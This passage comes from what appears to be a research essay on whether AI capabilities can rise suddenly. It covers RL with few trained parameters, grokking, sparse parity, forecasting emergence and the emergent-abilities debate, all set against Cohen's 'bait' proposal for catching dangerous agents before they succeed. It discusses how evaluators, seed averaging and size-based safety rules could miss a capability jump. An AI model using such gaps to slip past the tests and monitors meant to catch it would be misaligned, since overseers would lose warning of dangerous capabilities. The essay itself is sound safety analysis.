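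In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reduced the trainable part much further. They fixed a few random directions in which the model's parameters could change and trained only the numbers that set how far to move in each direction. Many layers shared the same numbers. With 13 such numbers, the entire change to the model takes up 26 bytes.

This method was tested on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, using GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. RL raised the score from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters and to 95% with 120. Supervised training of the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%.

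The starting score is in doubt, however. A table in the same paper gives the untrained model 88.2% on GSM8K and gives 76.0% to a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. If 88.2% is right, 13 parameters added three or four points instead of fifteen. The results on harder tests leave more room for improvement:

| Parameters trained with RL | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of six tests |
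|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 3.3% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 74.6% | 16.0% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 76.6% | 16.7% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 78.2% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 55.2% |

Training 13 parameters gave two-thirds of the average gain from training all the model's parameters, and training 196 gave 87%. Morris and colleagues took the first and last rows from another group's work, so small differences in testing may have affected these shares. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the untrained model's 3.3% amounts to solving one.

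The training on GSM8K went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each, so it used 90,000 marks to find those 13 numbers. The size of the final change, 26 bytes, therefore doesn't show how much feedback the model needed. But the model can't have learned mathematics from scratch, because a mathematics course doesn't fit into 26 bytes. Morris and colleagues suggested that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for instance towards longer answers.

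The differences between models support this. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get most of the gain. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, so its results may understate how many trained parameters models generally need. The experiments covered only mathematics.

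Morris and colleagues also proposed a reason why RL can do more with less information. A model that learns from a written solution has to reproduce all of it, including choices of wording that don't affect whether the answer is right. A pass-or-fail mark in RL carries only one bit of information, but that bit is about the task. Over many attempts, whatever helps the model succeed is repeatedly associated with high marks, while irrelevant differences between attempts average out.

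This explanation works only if the model is already close to being able to do the task. If it never succeeds, every mark is the same and it learns nothing. Learning many unrelated facts one bit at a time is also very slow. In *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a small experiment on a personal blog, RL with pass-or-fail marks took about ten times as long as supervised training to learn something that wasn't already in the model. This is weak evidence, but it is consistent with what the bit count predicts.

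Giving the learner more information per attempt doesn't speed it up in proportion either. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) describes an RL system that needed less than half as many steps when it received written criticism of its failures as well as a score. Even a short paragraph of criticism can carry far more than two bits, so most of that extra capacity didn't speed up learning.

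### Does RL add skills or select them?

If a pretrained model already has a dangerous skill and RL merely selects it, a good enough safety test could find the skill before RL makes it reliable, but no test could do so if RL creates the skill.

It also matters for the |*O*| limit, which assumes that an agent always carries out the best plan it has. A model that could solve a problem but usually takes the wrong approach violates that assumption. Its pass rate can rise sharply after a change that gives it no new information about the world.

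Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used 120 problems from the AIME, a hard American school competition, to compare Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained with RL. RL had raised the pass rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright, I have this problem", so they forced the base model to begin its answers with "Alright". This one word raised the base model's pass rate to 13.2%, an increase about 35% as large as the gain from RL.

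They then let the untrained model write its answers, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. These substitutions affected about 4% of tokens and brought the pass rate to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain. When they kept the untrained model's most likely token at the points of disagreement, after the same opening word, the pass rate was only 14.7%.

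These results suggest that the untrained model can write most of the answer if something steers it at the right moments. But the trained model still gave substantial help. The answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the 4% it chose came to roughly 250 tokens per answer, and it had to read the whole answer so far to choose each one.

Other work that Zhang and colleagues review also points towards selection. In 2025, Yue and co-authors found that untrained models catch up with their RL-trained versions if both get enough attempts at each problem and a single success counts as solving it. RL seems to make a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, and to reduce the variety of what it tries. In the AIME experiment, the trained model solved 61.4% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, while the untrained model with occasional help solved 67.5%.

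How reassuring this is depends on the test. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts has a pass rate of about 0.4%. An evaluator who makes ten attempts will probably see no successes, and a later rise to 90% will look like a new skill. Cohen's bait would make an agent reveal itself much earlier.

The same experiments also gave evidence against the simplest version of the selection theory. If RL only made a model's most likely answers even more likely, sampling more heavily from those answers should have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues found that this raised the untrained model's score on the easier MATH-500 test from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for RL. It gave no consistent gain on the AIME problems. Rules for inserting words such as "Wait", which often precede a correction, didn't reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later choices either.

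Several experiments suggest that RL can combine a model's existing skills into new ones. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A solution's structure is the order of its operations and how they fit together. After RL, the model solved puzzles with more numbers than it had trained on and used structures that were absent from its training. It learned the structures in a consistent order, starting with shallow ones that divide the calculation evenly.

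A model must already have the component skills before RL can teach it to combine them. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), researchers taught a small Llama model the component skills by supervised training, then used RL on tasks that combine them. The model reached 37% on zero-shot problems, which were the furthest from its training examples. Supervised training directly on the combined tasks gave worse results on those problems but better results on familiar ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a similar account, in which RL makes the model better at subtasks it can already solve and so builds chains of reasoning that the original model lacked.

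Gains are smaller when a component is missing. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) tested whether models that had practised sorting data along one dimension could handle points in several dimensions. The earlier practice helped little with this task, which requires one new operation, splitting the points along a chosen dimension. Practice on formal problems also gave only modest gains on the same problems written in everyday language.

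So RL partly selects skills the model already has and partly adds new ones. It can produce a combination of skills that the model almost never produced before, but it has trouble supplying a component skill that the model lacks. Testing the component skills therefore gives an evaluator a better chance of some warning than testing only the finished skill. The evidence comes mostly from small models and from mathematics or puzzles, where a program can check every answer, and it may not apply to the largest training runs.

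### Gains without any new observation

An agent can also get better without observing anything new. Suppose it has a scrambled copy of a password, like the ones websites store, and knows how the scrambling works. Only one likely password produces that copy, so the agent already has enough information to identify it. But it may have to try billions of candidates on its own computer to find it. Once it does, its chance of logging in goes from almost zero to certainty.

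This violates the |*O*| limit's assumption that an agent finds its best plan instantly. If an agent receives no signals, |*O*| is 1, so the limit implies that its chance of success can never rise.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and other board games by playing against itself. It started with the rules and no human games, and it became better than any human player. By the usual measures of information, it learned almost nothing, since the rules and the training program are short and everything else follows from them. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that this can't be right, because the trained program contains megabytes of chess knowledge.

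One proposal measures information relative to an observer with limited computing time. Among all programs that can predict the data within the time limit, it selects the one that minimises the program's length plus the average number of bits still needed to describe the data. The length of that program is the data's *epiplexity*, which measures how much structure the observer can learn. The remaining bits measure what looks random to the observer. Processing data can create information for an observer with limited computing time, but not for one with unlimited time.

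Finzi and colleagues showed this with rows of black and white cells that change according to a simple fixed rule. They ran each rule for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. One rule was so simple that the models learned it quickly and then had nothing left to learn. Another produced rows that the models never learned to predict. With a third, the models kept improving as they got more computing power, because the rule had created patterns they could learn. All three rules are equally short, so a rule's length doesn't indicate how much an agent can learn by working out its consequences.

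Restricting an agent's cameras and network connection therefore doesn't affect this source of improvement. Epiplexity measures how much structure an observer can learn, but it doesn't predict whether the improvement will come suddenly, and Finzi and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee success at any particular task. Self-play need not produce jumps between learning steps. According to Ord, RL agents for games such as Go passed the human range without a kink in the learning curve.

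Thinking for longer when a model is in use has the same effect on the limit, but it happens after training, when there may be no one checking every step. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord found that for OpenAI's reasoning models, 100 times as much thinking at run time gives about the same gain as 10,000 times as much RL training. An online version of the essay, *How well does RL scale?*, reports that 10,000 times as much RL training raised the AIME score from about 26% to 88% across OpenAI's o1 and o3 models.

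Those figures imply that 100 times as much thinking could raise a score from about 20% to 80%. Training on that scale takes a developer a long time, but a user with enough money can multiply a model's thinking time by 100 in an afternoon. If the operators tested the model only with the shorter thinking time, they would see a jump with no training in between. The exact ratio is uncertain because there is little data on how RL scales, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects.

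How much extra thinking can raise a very small chance of success depends on how the agent thinks. If it drafts *n* plans independently, each with a chance *p* of success, and always recognises one that will work, its overall chance is at most *n* × *p*. With 100 times as many drafts, a one-in-a-million chance becomes at most one in 10,000, which is still far from 90%. Operators could limit this kind of jump by increasing thinking time in small stages and testing at each one. But an agent that builds each draft on what it worked out in the previous one can do much better than *n* × *p*, and no comparable limit is known for it.

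## Training experiments: skills that appear suddenly within one run

A network can train for thousands of steps with no visible improvement on a task, then master it in a small fraction of the run. Researchers have produced this pattern many times in small experiments, and since 2025 also in RL with language models. In these experiments, as in Cohen's proposal, the checks are the learning steps of a single run, so the results are directly relevant to his claim that jumps are unlikely.

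In most of these experiments, the network was changing internally long before its performance changed. Whether anyone could have used these changes as a warning depends on how much they would have needed to know about the solution beforehand.

### Sparse parity, a task without partial credit

In a task called sparse parity, a network is trained on many labelled strings of random bits, each say 50 bits long, and has to learn to label new ones. The label depends on only three positions, such as the 4th, 17th and 32nd, which the network isn't told. A string is "odd" or "even" according to how many of those three bits are 1. If the three bits are 1, 0 and 1, the label is "even".

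A learner that has found two of the three positions still guesses right exactly half the time, because the third bit is as likely to be 1 as 0. There are 19,600 ways to choose three positions out of 50, and every wrong choice gives an accuracy of 50%. The search is hard even though twenty labelled strings usually provide enough information to identify the right choice, with each string ruling out about half of the choices that remain.

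In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of network on strings of 10 to 30 bits with two to four hidden positions. With a suitable learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs in every setting reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. In almost every kind of network, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose steeply.

In a million runs, Barak and colleagues saw none that succeeded almost immediately. This suggests the networks didn't find the right positions by luck. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so it should have finished some runs almost at once. How long a run took depended mostly on the network's random starting parameters, and much less on which strings it saw.

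What happens instead is that each training step pulls slightly harder on the parameters for the hidden positions than on the others. The difference is too small to affect accuracy at first, but it accumulates. Barak and colleagues proved this for some simplified networks. One of them splits the string into three groups with one hidden position in each, computes a weighted sum for each group, and multiplies the three sums. The weight *w* on each hidden bit grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two such weights, and since all three are equal,

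$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^2, \quad\text{so}\quad w = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

if every weight starts at 1. The weights on the irrelevant bits stay at 1. With 101 bits in each group, this equation gives approximately the following accuracies:

| Time *t* | Weight on each hidden bit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 93% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 99.9% |

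By the halfway point the weight has doubled, but accuracy has barely changed. Training in this model is deterministic, and the same equation produces both the plateau and the steep rise.

Barak and colleagues also measured hidden progress in ordinary networks by tracking how far the parameters had moved from their starting values. This distance grew steadily during the plateau, and it behaved differently when the network trained on meaningless labels. Anyone can calculate it without knowing the hidden positions, but it only suggests that the network is learning something, not which skill it is learning or when that skill will appear. They also calculated how much more strongly training acts on the hidden positions than on the others, which requires knowing the hidden positions.

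In two kinds of network, error fell steadily from the start, with no plateau. Both were wide networks that used a polynomial where most networks use a simpler function. So whether a sudden rise occurs depends on the network as well as the task.

Sparse parity is still a standard test case. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) uses it to test a method for shortening the plateau. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) can predict where the transition falls and how sharp it is, but as the dataset grows rather than over successive training steps. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) found similar behaviour in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. When the task was to add up numbers in a moving window, the model's attention, which selects the parts of the input to use, improved gradually before performance improved suddenly.

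### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, described networks that first memorise their training examples and learn the general rule only much later. In their best-known example, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 (arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours) and had to fill in the other half. It got nearly all its training examples right in under 1,000 steps, but on the other half, it showed very little sign of learning before 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near 1,000,000.

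Those numbers are consistent with an improvement that took hundreds of thousands of steps, though it looks abrupt on a graph with a logarithmic scale. If it did take that long, an operator who tested the network every 1,000 steps would have had hundreds of chances to notice it.

Grokking is also evidence against the idea that limiting observations makes learning smoother. Once the network has seen every training example, all further improvement comes from reprocessing old data. Giving it fewer examples lengthens the plateau before it learns the rule. When Power and colleagues trained on 25–30% of the entries in another table, removing one more percentage point raised the median time to 99% accuracy by 40–50%. With plenty of data, the network learned the rule at about the same time as the examples. This doesn't refute Cohen, because he proposed limiting the signals per step, not the total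 amount of data.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what a small transformer was doing during such a plateau. The network learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of all possible sums. The finished network represents each number as an angle on a dial, adds the two angles, and reads off the result, as when adding five hours to nine o'clock gives two o'clock. It uses five dials that turn at different speeds, or frequencies. Removing these frequencies from the network's calculations reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

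They then tested two altered versions of the network from each earlier stage of training. One kept only the five frequencies, to show how well the dial method worked by itself. The other removed only those five, to show how much the network still relied on memorised answers. In the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training examples), the network memorised answers. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it built the dial method, but its results on new sums stayed poor. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, it lost the memorised answers, and its accuracy on new sums rose sharply only then.

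So the mechanism was there well before the skill became visible. But Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies by studying the finished network, and they wrote that they could not predict when the change would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, says that researchers usually analyse the completed mechanism first and then measure earlier versions of the network against it.

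According to that review, a later theory, from 2023, explains grokking as a competition between memorisation and the general rule. In this theory, the general rule eventually replaces memorisation because it needs smaller parameters, and weight decay, a standard training method, penalises large ones. The theory correctly predicted that a network can lose the rule after learning it, for instance if training continues on too few examples.

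It is less clear how much grokking matters outside such experiments. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed. Large language models train on so much text that they have less opportunity to memorise it all before they generalise.

### Forecasting the rise

Several groups have since looked for warning signs that don't require a finished network. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) switched off parts of the network at random and found that the effect on accuracy became more variable shortly before grokking. *ILDR* (2026) measures how cleanly the network separates different answers internally. It also reports that the overall size of the parameters, a popular indicator, usually changes only at the transition or afterwards. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape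 Geometry* (2026) measures how training steps interact with the curvature of the error surface, and treats a rise to more than ten times the starting level as a warning. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) used a similar measure and found that lower learning rates give more warning.

A signal that rises before a jump may also rise when no jump follows, so an early rise alone isn't enough for a forecast. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, criticises earlier work for not measuring these false alarms and tries to correct this. The paper is a single-author preprint and covers only small models, but Howe committed publicly to the predictions before running the tests and reports the ones that failed.

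Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random starts, to forecast when each would acquire *induction*, the skill of continuing a sequence by copying what followed the last time it appeared. Earlier research had found that induction depends on a simpler component that attends to the previous token. After this component passed a fixed level, induction followed a median of 975 steps later, about 15% of the training run. Runs that formed the component earlier almost always acquired induction earlier too. The ordinary training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, predicted this order equally well but gave only about 50 steps of warning.

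Howe then applied the rule to new models without changing it. For each run, the rule predicted a 300-step window in which induction would appear. The prediction was correct in all 10 runs with a different model size and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

The rule failed when Howe designed a language in which the component was useful even without induction. Ten models that could not learn induction still formed the component, and all ten set off the alarm. Also requiring an early sign of induction in the model's behaviour removed these false alarms and still gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. In separate grokking experiments, a signal that used no knowledge of the task seemed at first to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it produced false alarms on new runs.

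An evaluator using Howe's method doesn't need to have seen a finished network of the same kind, but must know which component the skill depends on. Researchers know this for induction because they have studied it for years, but they are unlikely to know it for a dangerous skill that no model has had before.

### From no successes to nearly all

A language model in RL can get stuck for a simpler reason: it learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail.

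*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied this with puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the factories, so no model could have learned it in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, HAS, the program must accept a robot if its tape contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of these puzzles even with 128 attempts at each.

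Sun and colleagues trained this model on 742 HAS puzzles and kept 100 others for testing. Each training step used 768 attempts. When they rewarded only programs that passed every test case, the model learned nothing. When they rewarded the share of test cases passed, it improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct.

They then continued training the model that had learned from partial credit, but rewarded it only for full solutions. For about 450 steps its pass rate stayed below 1%. Then it found a strategy that worked, and its pass rate rose abruptly, eventually reaching 100% on the whole family. Their runs took about three days per 1,000 steps on 16 processors, so the plateau lasted roughly 32 hours.

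A simplified calculation shows why the rise is so steep. Suppose a model chooses between an approach that works, with probability *p*, and one that doesn't. Successes are rare when *p* is small, and each one raises *p* by a certain percentage of its current value. The growth of *p* is therefore proportional to *p* × *p*. Taking into account that growth slows as *p* approaches 1, the simplest policy gradient method gives

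$$\frac{dp}{dt} = c\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where *c* sets the speed of learning. For small *p*, this is the same kind of equation as the one for sparse parity. A model that starts at 0.1% spends about half of its time on the way to 10% just getting to 0.2%. If it takes 1,000 steps to reach 10%, it needs only about 27 more to reach 90%, which would be about two hours at the speed of the Manufactoria runs. With a starting chance of one in a million, the climb to 10% takes nearly 38,000 times as long as the climb from 10% to 90%.

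The probability rises more steeply here than it does for an agent that learns a password one bit at a time, because each doubling takes about half as long as the one before instead of the same time. But it still passes through every value in between. Operators who test at every step would catch the rise, which daily tests could easily miss.

The only early sign in the Manufactoria run was the occasional full solution during the plateau. Anyone with access to the training log could count these solutions without knowing how to solve the puzzles. An outside evaluator who made 100 attempts at a pass rate of 0.5% would have had a 61% chance of seeing no success.

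Gains in partial credit didn't reliably predict whether the model would go on to find full solutions. On a harder family called PREPEND, the share of test cases passed also rose a little and then stalled, but the model never produced a full solution. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues replaced partial credit with practice on easier puzzles, and the difficulty of those puzzles didn't reliably predict whether they would help. Practice on matching colour patterns led to near-complete mastery of HAS, while practice on reading colours as numbers, which was about equally difficult, left the model stuck.

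The sudden rise also occurred with another model and on other tasks. Nemotron, a 14-billion-parameter model from a different family, showed it on HAS. Qwen showed it on other Manufactoria puzzles and on writing simulations of bouncing balls, where its pass rate jumped to about 70% around step 200. Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but it differs from what Power and colleagues described, because the model doesn't memorise its training problems first. The published settings list a single random seed, so the length of any one plateau may depend heavily on chance.

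Other experiments give different results on how to get a model off the plateau. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tried several methods on a task of finding a path through a network of points. When the model never produced a correct answer, finer-grained rewards and incentives for variety failed, but mixing in easier problems worked. In Manufactoria, partial credit helped with HAS but not with PREPEND, so the difference in results may come from the task. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) used a chain of parity problems, in which a correct answer is so improbable that ordinary RL fails. Showing the model part of the solution made the task learnable.

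In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of when plateaus occur. They consider a model that can already do each step of a problem but must learn to combine many steps. If the training set contains problems of every length, success on shorter ones makes slightly longer ones achievable, and progress is steady. If it contains only short and much longer problems, the model masters the short ones, stalls, and later improves suddenly. In their multiplication experiments, models trained on a gradual range of difficulty moved steadily to longer numbers, but when there were large gaps in difficulty, performance on longer numbers either stayed flat for a long time and then jumped, or never improved.

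This theory gives developers some warning of a sudden jump without their having to know the solution in advance. Before training starts, they can look for gaps in difficulty among the problems and fill them if they want skill to rise more smoothly. But difficulty is hard to judge when nobody knows how the model will solve the problems, and the theory's proofs apply to a very simple network.

Large training runs usually mix many kinds of problem, and their average results tend to look smooth. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes RL on a trillion-parameter model, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt climbed steadily throughout training, but the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose only in the early phase. These results are evidence against a jump in overall ability, but they can't rule out jumps on individual kinds of problem. If a model learns a thousand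 narrow skills abruptly, each at a different time, its average score still rises smoothly. For this reason, Sun and colleagues recommend separately tracking the problems that a model never solves.

### One run and the average of many

Averaging over repeated runs can hide jumps in the same way. A *random seed* is a number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the network's starting parameters and the order of its examples. Howe's 30 models differed only in their seeds, and they acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An average of their learning curves would rise over about 1,750 steps, even though each model acquired the skill much more quickly.

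Seeds can also determine whether a model learns a skill at all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 copies at each model size, each with a different seed. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, separating the copies that could add the longer numbers from those that could not.

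A second experiment used 80 model copies trained to turn statements into questions. The correct rule is to move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "The dog that is barking can swim" becomes "Can the dog that is barking swim?" A model that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb would move "is" instead. The training questions fitted both rules, and the test sentences showed which rule each copy had learned. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70%, because they followed neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

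Each three-layer model is right about 70% of the time, so their average describes any one of them well. If 70% of the six-layer copies had scored 100% and the rest 0%, their average would also have been 70%, but it would have meant a 70% chance that any particular copy had the complete skill. This difference matters for a safety test. Retesting one copy wouldn't reveal the split, because that copy would succeed every time or fail every time.

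Zhao and colleagues found two clusters in a pretrained language model too. They took the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, and trained 80 copies further on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. One cluster scored near zero because the models didn't answer in the required format. The other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Most of this difference comes from following the format, so it is weaker evidence about sudden gains in knowledge or reasoning. Training all 80 copies from scratch would also have been a better test, but far more expensive.

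The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the probability the model gave to the right answer, so they weren't caused by pass-or-fail scoring. By contrast, the distribution of ordinary training loss across the 80 copies had a single smooth peak, so a developer watching only the loss would have no sign that the copies differed so much.

Developers who train many copies of a model can see a skill coming without understanding how it works. As Zhao and colleagues increased the size of their addition models, the share of successful copies mostly grew gradually, even where the most common score jumped. So a few copies succeeded at sizes where most still failed, and someone who tested all 200 would have seen them. Developers of the largest models can't afford to train 200 copies, so they see one outcome and can't tell how likely the others were.

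## Experiments across model sizes: steady gains that look sudden

Take a task of *n* steps, all of which must succeed, and an agent that gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened on the steps before. It completes two steps with probability *p* × *p*, and the whole task with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

For a task of 32 steps, this gives:

| Chance of each step | Chance of all 32 |
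|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 4 billion |
| 65% | 1 in a million |
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.7% | 91% |

When the reliability of each step rises from 80% to 90%, the agent still completes only 3.4% of its tasks. When it rises to 99%, the agent completes 72%. Researchers who compare models of increasing size and count only completed tasks may therefore see a sudden jump where the reliability of each step has been rising steadily.

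On a 32-step plan, Cohen's leap from one in a million to 90% needs a rise from about 65% to 99.7% per step. For longer plans it is easier to count failures. If each step fails with a small probability *ε*, then

$$p^n = (1-\varepsilon)^n \approx e^{-n\varepsilon}$$

Halving *ε* therefore replaces the success probability with its square root. However long the plan is, seven halvings raise a success probability of one in a million to one in a thousand, then 3%, 18%, 42%, 65%, 81% and 90%.

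The same calculation applies to a series of models as to a single learning agent. Suppose a model's chance of completing a task is just below one in a million, too low for it to try. If the next model halves the failure rate at each step, its chance is about one in a thousand, so it tries the task and nearly always fails. If the next model instead cuts that failure rate to a tenth, its chance is about 25%, and the first attempt anyone sees succeeds one time in four. Compounding across steps makes the rise steep, but whether it amounts to a jump depends on how far apart the models are.

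### Repairs, and failures that come together

Real agents can often repair their mistakes. Suppose an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and can tell when a step has failed and retry it once. Both tries fail only 1% of the time, so each step now succeeds 99% of the time. The agent completes 72% of its 32-step tasks instead of 3.4%, although it is no better at any single try. The ability to notice failures may also improve from one model to the next. If a new model makes half as many errors as its predecessor and misses half as large a share of them, it leaves a quarter as many uncorrected.

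A small observation space does little to prevent an agent from retrying failed steps, because the agent needs only one yes-or-no signal per step to know when to retry. It stays on the *p<sup>n</sup>* curve only if it gets no feedback at all or can't repeat a failed step, for example because the failure set off an alarm.

The formula also assumes that failures are independent. Suppose an agent still gets 90% of steps right on average, but gets every step right on nine tasks in ten and every step wrong on the tenth. It then completes 90% of its tasks, and as *p* rises across model sizes, its overall score rises at the same rate. On any one task, though, it switches directly from getting every step wrong to getting every step right.

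### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 and 2023, researchers disagreed about whether large language models had already shown such jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) listed dozens of abilities that smaller models seemed to lack and larger ones had. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

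On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, where the score rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. On another test, Word in Context, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at its largest size of 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the design changes GPT-3's developers had suggested.

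The following year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most such jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Take the sum 5,678 + 7,654, which is 13,332. A model that answers 13,432 has one digit wrong. Exact-match scoring gives it zero, the same as for a random string of digits. A score that counts wrong digits gives it credit for the other four. For five-digit answers, if each digit is right with the same probability, independently of the others, the two scores compare like this:

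| Chance of each digit | Answers exactly right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

From each row to the next, the chance of a correct digit rises by 20 percentage points and the average number of wrong digits falls by one. The share of exact answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the top row has a 78% chance of getting none right, in which case it would appear to lack the ability altogether.

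Schaeffer and his co-authors tested four GPT-3 models on four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. When they scored the same answers by the number of changes needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly with model size. They then returned to exact match with more test questions, and every model scored above chance. The two largest models had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold difference, so even a gradual improvement between those sizes would have looked sudden.

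Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent on it appeared under just two scores, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. By choosing similarly strict scores, they could also make image networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly.

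This explains the arithmetic results well, but the jump in exact answers is still real. In many plans, only complete success counts. An intruder with nine digits of a ten-digit code can't get in, and a program with one wrong instruction may do nothing. The chance of getting the whole code is what matters to someone worried about a break-in, and it does rise steeply. In 2024, Quanta Magazine reported other scientists' objection that the work didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence.

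For Cohen's question, the extra test questions matter more than the change in scoring method. With more questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the sums occasionally got them right, even under all-or-nothing marking. Cohen's bait is meant to reveal probabilities this small.

### Thresholds under gentler scoring

Wei and his co-authors had already considered harsh scoring as an explanation. They agreed that exact match could hide gradual gains in long answers. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that larger models predicted the right answer better even while scores were still near chance. But they called the explanation incomplete because scores also rose suddenly on tests where the model only picks an option, which involves no string of digits whose probabilities multiply.

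In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared the models by pretraining loss, their error in predicting text, rather than by size. Models with the same loss did about equally well on twelve tests, whether they had reached that loss through more parameters or more data.

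On eight of the tests, scores rose smoothly as loss fell. On the other four, models stayed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Those four were GSM8K, its Chinese translation, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects), and C-Eval (a similar set in Chinese).

Du and his co-authors then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with measures that give partial credit. The threshold remained when they used the probability that the model gave to the right option. They also used the Brier score, one of the scores that Schaeffer and his co-authors had recommended. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only to the level that a model can reach without knowing any of the answers.

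With four options, a model that always puts all its confidence in a random one has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by becoming less overconfident, without learning any answers. According to Du and colleagues, the models beat 0.75 only after passing the threshold. Steady improvement on a score that gives partial credit therefore doesn't prove that the ability itself was growing.

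Once loss fell below 2.2, though, scores climbed gradually rather than jumping, and frequent enough testing would have shown the climb. Forecasters still couldn't have predicted where the rise would start from earlier models, because those models all scored at chance level. The value of 2.2 is specific to this text and this way of dividing it into tokens, so other developers can't use it as a warning level. Du and his co-authors also had no evidence that further thresholds exist at larger scales.

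Loss thresholds also explain why the model sizes in Wei's list are not fixed. A smaller model can reach the same loss if its developers train it on more text. LLaMA-13B, for example, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU. A safety rule that applies only to models above a certain size would miss such a model.

The dispute continues in more recent work. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes abrupt improvements on particular tasks that are hard to predict from smaller models. The textbook-style account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the suddenness as contested, and shows underlying measures that change smoothly alongside accuracy scores that jump.

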